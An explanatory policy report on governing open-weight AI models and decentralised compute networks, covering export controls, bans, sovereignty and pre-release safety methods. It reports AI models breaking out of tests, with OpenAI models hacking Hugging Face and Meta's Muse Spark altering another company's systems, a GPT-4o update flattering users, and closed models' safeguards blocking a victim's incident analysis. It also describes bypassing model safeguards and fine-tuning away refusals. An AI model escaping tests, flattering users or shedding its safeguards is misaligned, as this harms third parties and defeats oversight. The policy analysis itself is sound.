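# Governing open-weight AI models and decentralised compute, and the case for states as participants

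## What are open-weight models and decentralised compute networks, and what would it mean to govern them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A decentralised compute network is a set of computers with many independent owners, who supply processing power for AI work under shared rules, often in return for cryptocurrency tokens. States usually oversee a technology through the companies that sell or operate it. This becomes less effective when copies of a model sit on private machines around the world, or when strangers can join and leave the network that runs it. Some policy writers now propose that governments take part in such infrastructure themselves.

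### Weights, training and hosting

Most current AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network text or images, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a chosen set of examples. It can give a model a new skill or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

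Engineers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication. Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many of these operations at once. Because the amount of computation roughly tracks what a model can do, lawmakers have made some rules apply only above a set number of FLOP.

A company can host a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests to it, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. The company can then refuse or withdraw access. Alternatively, it can publish the weights as a file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), publishing the weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

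Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model "open source" only if its training data and code are released along with its weights. Few developers release all three. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Someone who downloads such a model can change it freely but usually cannot rebuild it or check what it was trained on.

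### A model anyone can copy and a network anyone can join

The word "open" also covers two different arrangements. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model itself and then published the weights, so anyone can copy the model, although no outsider helped make it. A decentralised network can instead let many participants help make a model without giving anyone a copy.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), at the startup Pluralis Research, designed a network of that sort in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. It splits the model into consecutive blocks of layers and gives each participant one block. A participant could still collect every block over time by leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, participants with neighbouring blocks regularly scramble the boundary between them. One multiplies its outgoing weights by a random invertible matrix *T*, the next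 multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse *T*⁻¹, and both then delete *T*. The two changes cancel out, so the whole model computes what it did before, but blocks copied before and after a scramble no longer fit together. On two models, of about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 rounds of scrambling left the quality of predictions practically unchanged. Repairing mismatched blocks by fine-tuning took at least 60% as much training text as training from scratch. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the tests don't show how well the scheme would work on a leading model.

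The motive for this is financial. Contributors spend heavily on chips and electricity, and they can recover that spending only if users have to pay the network for access.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two terms that policy debates often mix up. In distributed training, a single organisation trains one model across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute machines and no central body coordinates them. Both rely on methods that let distant machines exchange data less often, but a regulator with questions about GPT-4.5 can contact OpenAI. When the paper was written, no training network was fully decentralised. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes progress since then, with a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet links. Participation was permissionless,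 meaning that anyone could join without approval.

Bittensor is an example of a network that pays for such work. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), it had 128 active "subnets" in March 2026, each devoted to one task, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. A participant's set of machines is called a node. Nodes called miners do the work, and nodes called validators score it. The network's software then creates new tokens, called TAO, and distributes them by score, with 41% going to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. TAO had a market value of about $3.4 billion at the time.

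Payment matters because volunteers do not provide enough machines. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) puts the peak of Folding@home, the largest volunteer network, at 1.2 billion billion operations per second, under a hundredth of what the chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could do. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, drew about 17 gigawatts of power on average in 2022, about seventy times what those Meta chips would draw. This is evidence of how much hardware a token can attract, but poor evidence of how much AI training it could buy, because Bitcoin mining does not use the floating-point arithmetic which AI training relies on.

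### Five abilities

A state governs an AI system to the extent that it can find out that an activity exists, identify who is responsible for it, set conditions that change what happens, stop it, and repair the harm it has done. "Governing" is a loose term, but each of these abilities can be tested in practice. For instance, if a court orders a service to stop, one can check a week later whether it has.

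| Ability | Hosted model | Downloaded model | Token-run network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | The owner can log every request | The release is public, private use is not | The network is public, but the work on each machine may not be |
| Say who is responsible | The owner | The developer for the release, then each user, if anyone can identify them | Many miners, validators and subnet owners, some of whom may hide their names |
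| Set conditions | Orders to the owner, who can filter requests and ban users | Duties on the developer before release and on hosting companies after it | Changes to the rules for scoring and payment, if those who control them agree |
| Stop | The owner shuts off access | No recall, though heavy use still needs costly chips | No single participant can halt it |
| Repair | One correction reaches every user | A corrected version reaches only those who install it | A correction needs agreement, and victims may find nobody to sue |

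The hosted column describes what an owner could do, but owners often do less. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that monitoring by the owners of closed models was immature and uneven.

States can still have some control over models whose weights have been downloaded. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing weights does not give everyone a capability at once, because running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres. The owners of those data centres are control points, meaning that a state can order them to act and their action changes what the system does. Some small models escape this control because they can run on a personal device.

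Any such point is hard to find in a token-run network. When a machine drops out of a peer-to-peer training run, the others can reorganise and carry on. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". But a network that keeps its weights from leaving has one advantage over a published file, because participants who agree on a correction can apply it to the only working copy.

### What openness gives and what it takes away

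The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses open weights in some of its safety research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several practical benefits: users can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer, they can adapt it to their own work, and the developer cannot later change it or take it away. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. Competition also lowers prices. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

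*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists decentralised power among the benefits of open weights, and warns that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their owners kept them closed. Long goes further and argues that decentralised networks lower the overall risk from advanced AI, because more people can see and steer what happens. Long works at Pluralis Research, which builds such networks. The argument depends on participants using their shared control well in an emergency, and nobody has yet seen whether they would.

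In practice, open models give users only limited independence. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the share reaching production was 12 percentage points lower for open models. The most common complaint was the cost of computing. Many users therefore pay a company to run the open model for them. They can choose between suppliers, and the state can regulate those companies.

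Releasing a model's weights has these benefits, but it removes nearly every safeguard that depends on controlling access. AISI names monitoring, filters, user bans and withdrawal of the model as safeguards that are lost. Training a model to refuse certain requests still has an effect after the weights are published, but users can often remove that training, and AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

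How much harm follows is harder to say. Bateman and colleagues, a group from AI companies, universities and civil society, found no compelling evidence in 2024 that a major company had released an open model it clearly should not have. The models have changed a good deal since then. In an October 2026 experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working one-click attacks for about $1,000 each. This was research, and a hosted model might do the same, but its owner could notice the requests and close the account.

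### How far open models trail

The Chinese companies Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen) make most of the leading open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. A country that adopts open models to avoid depending on a few American firms may therefore come to depend on a few Chinese firms for new versions, though it can keep using the version it has.

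*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A model's lag on this measure grows by a day each day, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

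The gap seems larger for cyberattacks. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Those networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers them weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities circulate without safeguards.

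The gap may not keep narrowing. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range, though it used Epoch AI's own index.

A lag measured in months can also mean a wide difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test, where top US models averaged 76.2%. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared them with private tests and concluded that they understate it by almost a factor of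 two. Private tests, however, may underrate open models, because testers often use outside hosts that may serve the models in degraded form.

### Two senses of sovereignty

Governments often discuss their position in terms of sovereignty, by which they mean at least two things. One is exclusive control, where the state alone decides what happens on its territory and depends on nobody. The other is effective influence, where the state can shape the outcomes it cares about even though others own much of the system. A ministry that runs Moonshot's Kimi model on its own servers has close to exclusive control over that copy, but it has no influence over how Moonshot trains the next version, and it probably imported the chips.

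*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost no country can have exclusive control over everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips, data and talent. It defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to make independent decisions and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on and spreads the risk among suppliers and allies. The two think tanks behind the paper, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, both receive money from Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose business if countries cut themselves off. But the argument about supply chains doesn't depend on trusting the think tanks, since no country makes every part. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) also treats sovereignty as a capacity that a state builds.

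"Sovereignty through participation" is a label for a family of proposals with no single author. They share the idea that a state that can neither forbid shared AI infrastructure nor build everything alone can gain influence by owning, operating and regulating part of it. In practice that could mean holding shares or tokens, running a node, or setting rules for models and services whose providers accept them. *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), makes a related case, recommending cooperative infrastructure and a stronger role in setting standards. A similar phrase appears in the title of O'Reilly's *AI Sovereignty and the Architecture of Participation*. Buying tokens or running a machine makes a government a participant, but it adds to the government's power to govern only if the government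 gains at least one of the five abilities by doing so.

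## What can a state still control once a model's weights are public?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

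The department could do this because the only usable copies ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Once people have downloaded a model, no single company controls every copy. A state can still give orders to companies that distribute the weights, run the model or build products on it, but each of those orders fails to reach some users.

### The order against Anthropic

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days after the release, the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the bypass as giving access to a cyberweapon.

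Anthropic disagreed, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the results are right, the order took away a hosted model and left people free to produce the same demonstration with a downloaded one.

The US Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter. Such letters let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tell a single company that it needs a licence without first proposing a general rule and collecting comments. The law firm Mayer Brown describes two legal grounds for the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). They were a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies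 essential to national security, and a regulation against diverting goods or technology to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order went far beyond the countries that regulation lists, since it applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

It was also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive its code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

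Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument Commerce would need to treat access to Fable as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights. Commerce might reply that users can still extract the model's abilities through distillation, or training another model on its answers. The essay considers this reply weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as this kind of export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

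In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority at least plausible but objected to how the government had used it. The facts were in dispute, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon blacklisting. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" and argued that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should write down the standard and the procedure. Anthropic took a similar position, accepting that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

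The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives the number as more than 100. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement entirely in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, but the withdrawal a week later probably left a court little to decide.

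The order had an effect even though its legal basis was doubtful. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government's ability to turn off the company's main product was a serious risk to that plan, and officials could use this risk to get new safeguards as well as a shutdown.

### Why the order would not recall a file

Weights fit export law better than hosted access does. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" because the file is the technology itself, so sending it abroad is plainly an export. But the law largely stops applying to weights once they are public, because export regulations exempt software that is already widely distributed. The Harvard Law Review essay notes a similar exception for information in economic sanctions law.

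The Biden administration followed this principle when it wrote the first American controls on weights in January 2025. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted open-weight models even above its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open one. A Chinese company could therefore have freed some American closed models from control by publishing the weights of a stronger model. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

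If Commerce sent Moonshot, or an American developer, a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, the developer could take down its download page and close its hosted service. It could not switch off a copy in a company's server room, and it would not know who had one. It also could not install a new filter on that copy, as Anthropic did with Fable.

### Who is left to take orders

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still lower the risk after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints, which are control points that many users have to pass through. A chokepoint's usefulness depends on whom the order binds and how easily everyone else can get around it.

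A state has the most control before release, because the developer still holds the only copies of the weights. The state can require tests, delay the release or forbid it. But such an order binds only developers within its jurisdiction and doesn't affect older versions that are already public. The United States could stop Meta from publishing the weights of its planned Muse Spark 1.2, but it has no such power over Moonshot or Z.ai.

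The United States could still put pressure on Chinese laboratories through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered listing several of them in 2025, and a listing would effectively block American access to their technology. That claim seems too strong for published weights, because the list restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and someone who downloads free weights may send it nothing. A listing would probably work mainly by making lawyers at large firms cautious.

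A state can order download sites under its jurisdiction to remove a model. Most people get weights from a few sites, of which Hugging Face, an American company, is the best known, so removal stops casual users from finding the model. Existing copies remain, and people can still use foreign sites or share the weights directly. The order is therefore most useful in the first hours after a release, when the government may not yet know what the model can do.

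A state can still regulate the cloud companies that host the models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running one of the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so many users depend on someone else's data centre. An order to stop hosting a model would bind Amazon, Google or Microsoft and inconvenience the customers who run it there. An essay in Lawfare in September mentioned a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Neither measure would stop foreign clouds or organisations with their own hardware from running them. Enforcement would also be difficult where a company rents out bare machines, because it may not know what its customers have loaded onto them, whereas a company that sells a ready-made Kimi service knows which model it is running.

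**Chips.** Export controls on chips bind the firms that make and ship them. The controls limit how much training a foreign developer can do and how many users it can serve, but they don't apply to model weights or to chips already delivered. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have reduced Chinese companies' computing resources, but notes that DeepSeek still built highly competitive models, partly through more efficient methods. An August article in Just Security concludes that such controls can buy time but cannot settle who leads in AI. The controls may also encourage open releases. Webster observes that a Chinese start-up short of chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model, but that others can run its models on their own chips if it publishes the weights.

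The state can also regulate the companies that build products on a model. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report of 18 November, describes a plan to make American firms name the Chinese models they use on their websites. Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would be covered. Officials hoped that embarrassment would discourage use without new restrictions, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The rule would miss private individuals, foreign companies and anyone willing to lie, but it would give the government information it lacks. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

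**Public procurement.** A government can refuse to buy products that contain a given model. This is the easiest measure to enforce because the government is the customer, and it binds agencies and any supplier that wants their business. It does not restrict private buyers, and that gap can matter. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay for its removal. Replacing a model should usually be easier than replacing network equipment, at least for a company that has not built too many of its systems around the model.

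### What a ban would require

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. A ban based on country of origin would outlaw small, harmless Qwen models and miss a dangerous American one. The government could instead ban models based on what they can do, but it would then need tests, a pass mark and an agency with the staff to apply them.

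Officials who ban an open-weight model have to decide when a modified copy still counts as the same model. Users fine-tune these models, combine them and publish the results under new names. A ban on one exact file would be useless within a day, but extending it to everything derived from that file could catch thousands of products whose makers don't know all the models they were built from.

Enforcement would start with download sites and cloud hosts. To keep a model only from foreigners, the sites would have to check every downloader's identity. An article in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the open access that makes these models useful, while doing little about misuse at home. To keep the model from everyone, the government would also need penalties for possession or use, and cooperation from countries where the file remained legal. This raises a problem of sovereignty,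 because another country might have built public services on a Chinese model and rented American servers to run them. An American ban could take those services offline even though that country's government had never objected to the model.

In the United States, a ban would also raise a free speech question. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export restrictions limited his ability to do so. He sued, and the litigation helped establish that the First Amendment can, in some circumstances, protect source code as speech. Opponents of AI regulation extend this reasoning to weights. They argued against SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, on the grounds that a law that makes weights harder to distribute is censorship.

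An essay in Lawfare rejects the comparison between weights and source code, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights only instruct a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the free-speech objection to SB 1047 was quite weak, although its contributors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. The distinction between code and weights seems right for most uses of weights, since people don't read them to learn what the sender thinks. It is less clear for researchers who study the weights themselves or publish modified ones to make a scientific point.

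In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights. American courts reviewing a system that requires permission before publication usually look for definite standards, short deadlines and a quick route to a judge. The June letter to Anthropic had none of these, so a law that followed Vagle's recommendation would also answer much of Rozenshtein's objection.

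Sanctions would run into a related problem, because the main American sanctions statute does not allow the president to block "informational materials". Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that Fable qualifies, and the Harvard Law Review essay described this as arguable. The exemption seems even more likely to cover a file that anyone can already download.

### American policy after Kimi K3

The American debate grew sharper in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. One independent index ranked it third among all models and another second, although Moonshot said it trailed the best closed models. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

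On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. But in mid-October, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had listed none of them over distillation. It was relying on procurement bans and support for American open models, while companies such as Anthropic made distillation technically harder. The disclosure plan that Reuters described in November fits the same pattern, since it appealed to officials as a way to avoid new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

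Industry had pushed back early. In July, 32 companies and organisations signed a joint statement defending open-weight models, which Nvidia hosted on its website. OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, signed later. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories by then, with Anthropic and Amazon still absent, and by September the Lawfare essay on hosting put the number at more than 230 besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The signatories had commercial reasons as well as principles, since Nvidia, for example, sells chips to everyone who runs a model, regardless of who trained it.

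The campaign seems to have influenced the government's new review of frontier models. In early June President Trump signed an executive order that called for voluntary government testing before release. On 4 August officials showed companies the resulting framework, which provides for a 30-day review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, so American open-weight models are exempt along with Chinese ones. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials said at the 4 August meeting that they were considering whether to add open-weight models.

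Adding open-weight models to the White House's AI framework would affect Meta more than Moonshot. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill. The White House had not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. No report of a change to the exemption had appeared by early December.

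Congress has focused on the market for models. The House committee's November report found that American firms were choosing Chinese models for their price, room for customisation and near-frontier performance, and that the United States had no open-weight competitor of similar price and quality. Its recommendations include building one, finding out which models are running where, and penalising those who illicitly extract American models' abilities. Amazon's Ergo could now be that competitor, though it trails the best Kimi model.

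### The case for restriction and the case against

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects to the exemption. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that publishing weights is a business decision that does not make a model safer. During a security test, a testing firm's mistake let Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta intends to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less. In an earlier article, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) made the same case for Chinese models, proposing mandatory safety tests for every model and a ban only on those that failed.

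Testers can remove an open model's safeguards and measure what it does without them, which is what a government most needs to know before an irreversible release. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to opponents who say that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, by distillation or fine-tuning. That is only partly convincing, because distillation creates a second model and leaves the first under its owner's control, and anyone who fine-tunes a hosted model does so through a service that the owner can close. Whether developers can make safeguards harder to remove is a technical question.

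The other common objection is that a ban would stop honest companies while criminals kept their copies. MacCarthy compares this to the argument against gun control and notes that countries ban guns anyway, with good results. The comparison is flawed because smugglers have to move every gun separately, whereas one leaked file can supply everybody. MacCarthy's point that a ban makes a model inconvenient to use is stronger. If the main download sites and clouds refuse to host a model, users have to find a trustworthy copy and a machine big enough to run it. That would put off most businesses and probably many unskilled attackers, but not an intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group. The value of a ban therefore depends on which attackers do most of the damage, and MacCarthy gives no figures on that.

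Restriction can also hinder defenders, as Uren illustrates with an incident from July. After OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the work because the material was full of real attack commands and the models' owners could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days without sensitive data leaving its machines. Closed-model companies could meet part of this need by giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but victims using a hosted service would still have to send their data to someone else.

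Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues more broadly against restriction. It recommends keeping a healthy mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread, and dropping ineffective export controls. It would address misuse through the firms that provide access to models, since they are often the best placed to act. MacCarthy's proposal relies on many of the same firms. The two sides disagree about whether those firms should have to refuse a model altogether, but much less about whether governments can still act through them.

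### Beijing's choice

China has more power than any other state over the leading open-weight models, because most of their developers are there. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, and infers that the government did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

Chinese officials have reasons to like open releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the high prices of American rivals. The companies have their own reasons, and Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in late 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". The House committee describes the releases as a state strategy to make other countries dependent, and says its money-making phase has begun.

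Webster thinks the policy is less settled than that. President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should encourage open source and sharing, and some listeners took this as a promise that open releases would continue. In the same speech, he called for AI to remain secure and controllable, with better measures against losing control of it. Chinese regulations likewise give development and security equal weight, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

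Webster doubts some observers' prediction that Chinese officials will clamp down on open models once these help dissidents to organise. The strongest models need expensive hardware, and anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China has to go through platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a likelier trigger for a clampdown. Officials may not have acted yet partly because Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in British and American tests. If so, their tolerance could shrink as Chinese models improve.

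Uren wrote in July that Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on new open-weight models. Moonshot nevertheless published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If China imposed such limits, foreign users would have to look elsewhere for new versions, and American officials would have no say in the decision.

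## Can a model be made safer before its weights are released?

A developer can fix a faulty model, or obey a government's order to fix it, as long as nobody else has the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted GPT-4o model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the old one. It could not have replaced every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

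Developers have four main ways to reduce the risk before release. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes its responses but does not remove the underlying knowledge. They can keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. They can train the model in ways meant to make later modification harder. Or they can leave the model unchanged and release it in stages, testing it with a few trusted users first.

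### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training does not hold up well once users have the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. A little more training can bring those abilities back, even by accident, when a user with harmless aims adapts the model to a new task. According to Casper and colleagues, people have deliberately fine-tuned thousands of published text models to stop refusing.

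Some models rarely refuse harmful requests to begin with. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, a few days before its weights were due to be released. CAISI (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network.

Kimi K3's limited skill protected the public more than its refusals did. It was tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, and it never reached the most serious outcome, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached it on an average of 20 flaws. But Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on an undefended simulated network in one of ten attempts.

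### Leaving dangerous material out

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI tested this idea on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on all the data. For the others, a program searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to let harmless documents back in. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation spent on training.

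The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what the filtering had left out, using up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. They also did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given a document containing the answer, and a model with a search tool might find such a document itself. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

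The experiment was also not very realistic. Its main measure was a multiple-choice test on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The researchers trained their models only until the models could get half of those questions right, whereas a leading model learns far more. Casper and colleagues, whose paper has the same two lead authors as this study, say it is unclear whether larger models would need much heavier filtering.

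An attack lasting thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker would still have to collect suitable text to train on. Nobody knows how hard that is, though it is probably easy for a state laboratory and could be very hard for an amateur.

Filtering seems to work best when the developer can remove most of a scientific field. It has worked less well on narrow topics and general tendencies such as toxic language, and one team found a filter ineffective on gpt-oss. Computer security may be especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For example, a programmer who knows how to avoid a flaw usually has a fair idea of how to exploit it.

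### What Moonshot's filter did

Moonshot tried filtering computer security material out of its training in October 2026. As the company increased the later stages of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

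It then compared the released version with one trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%.

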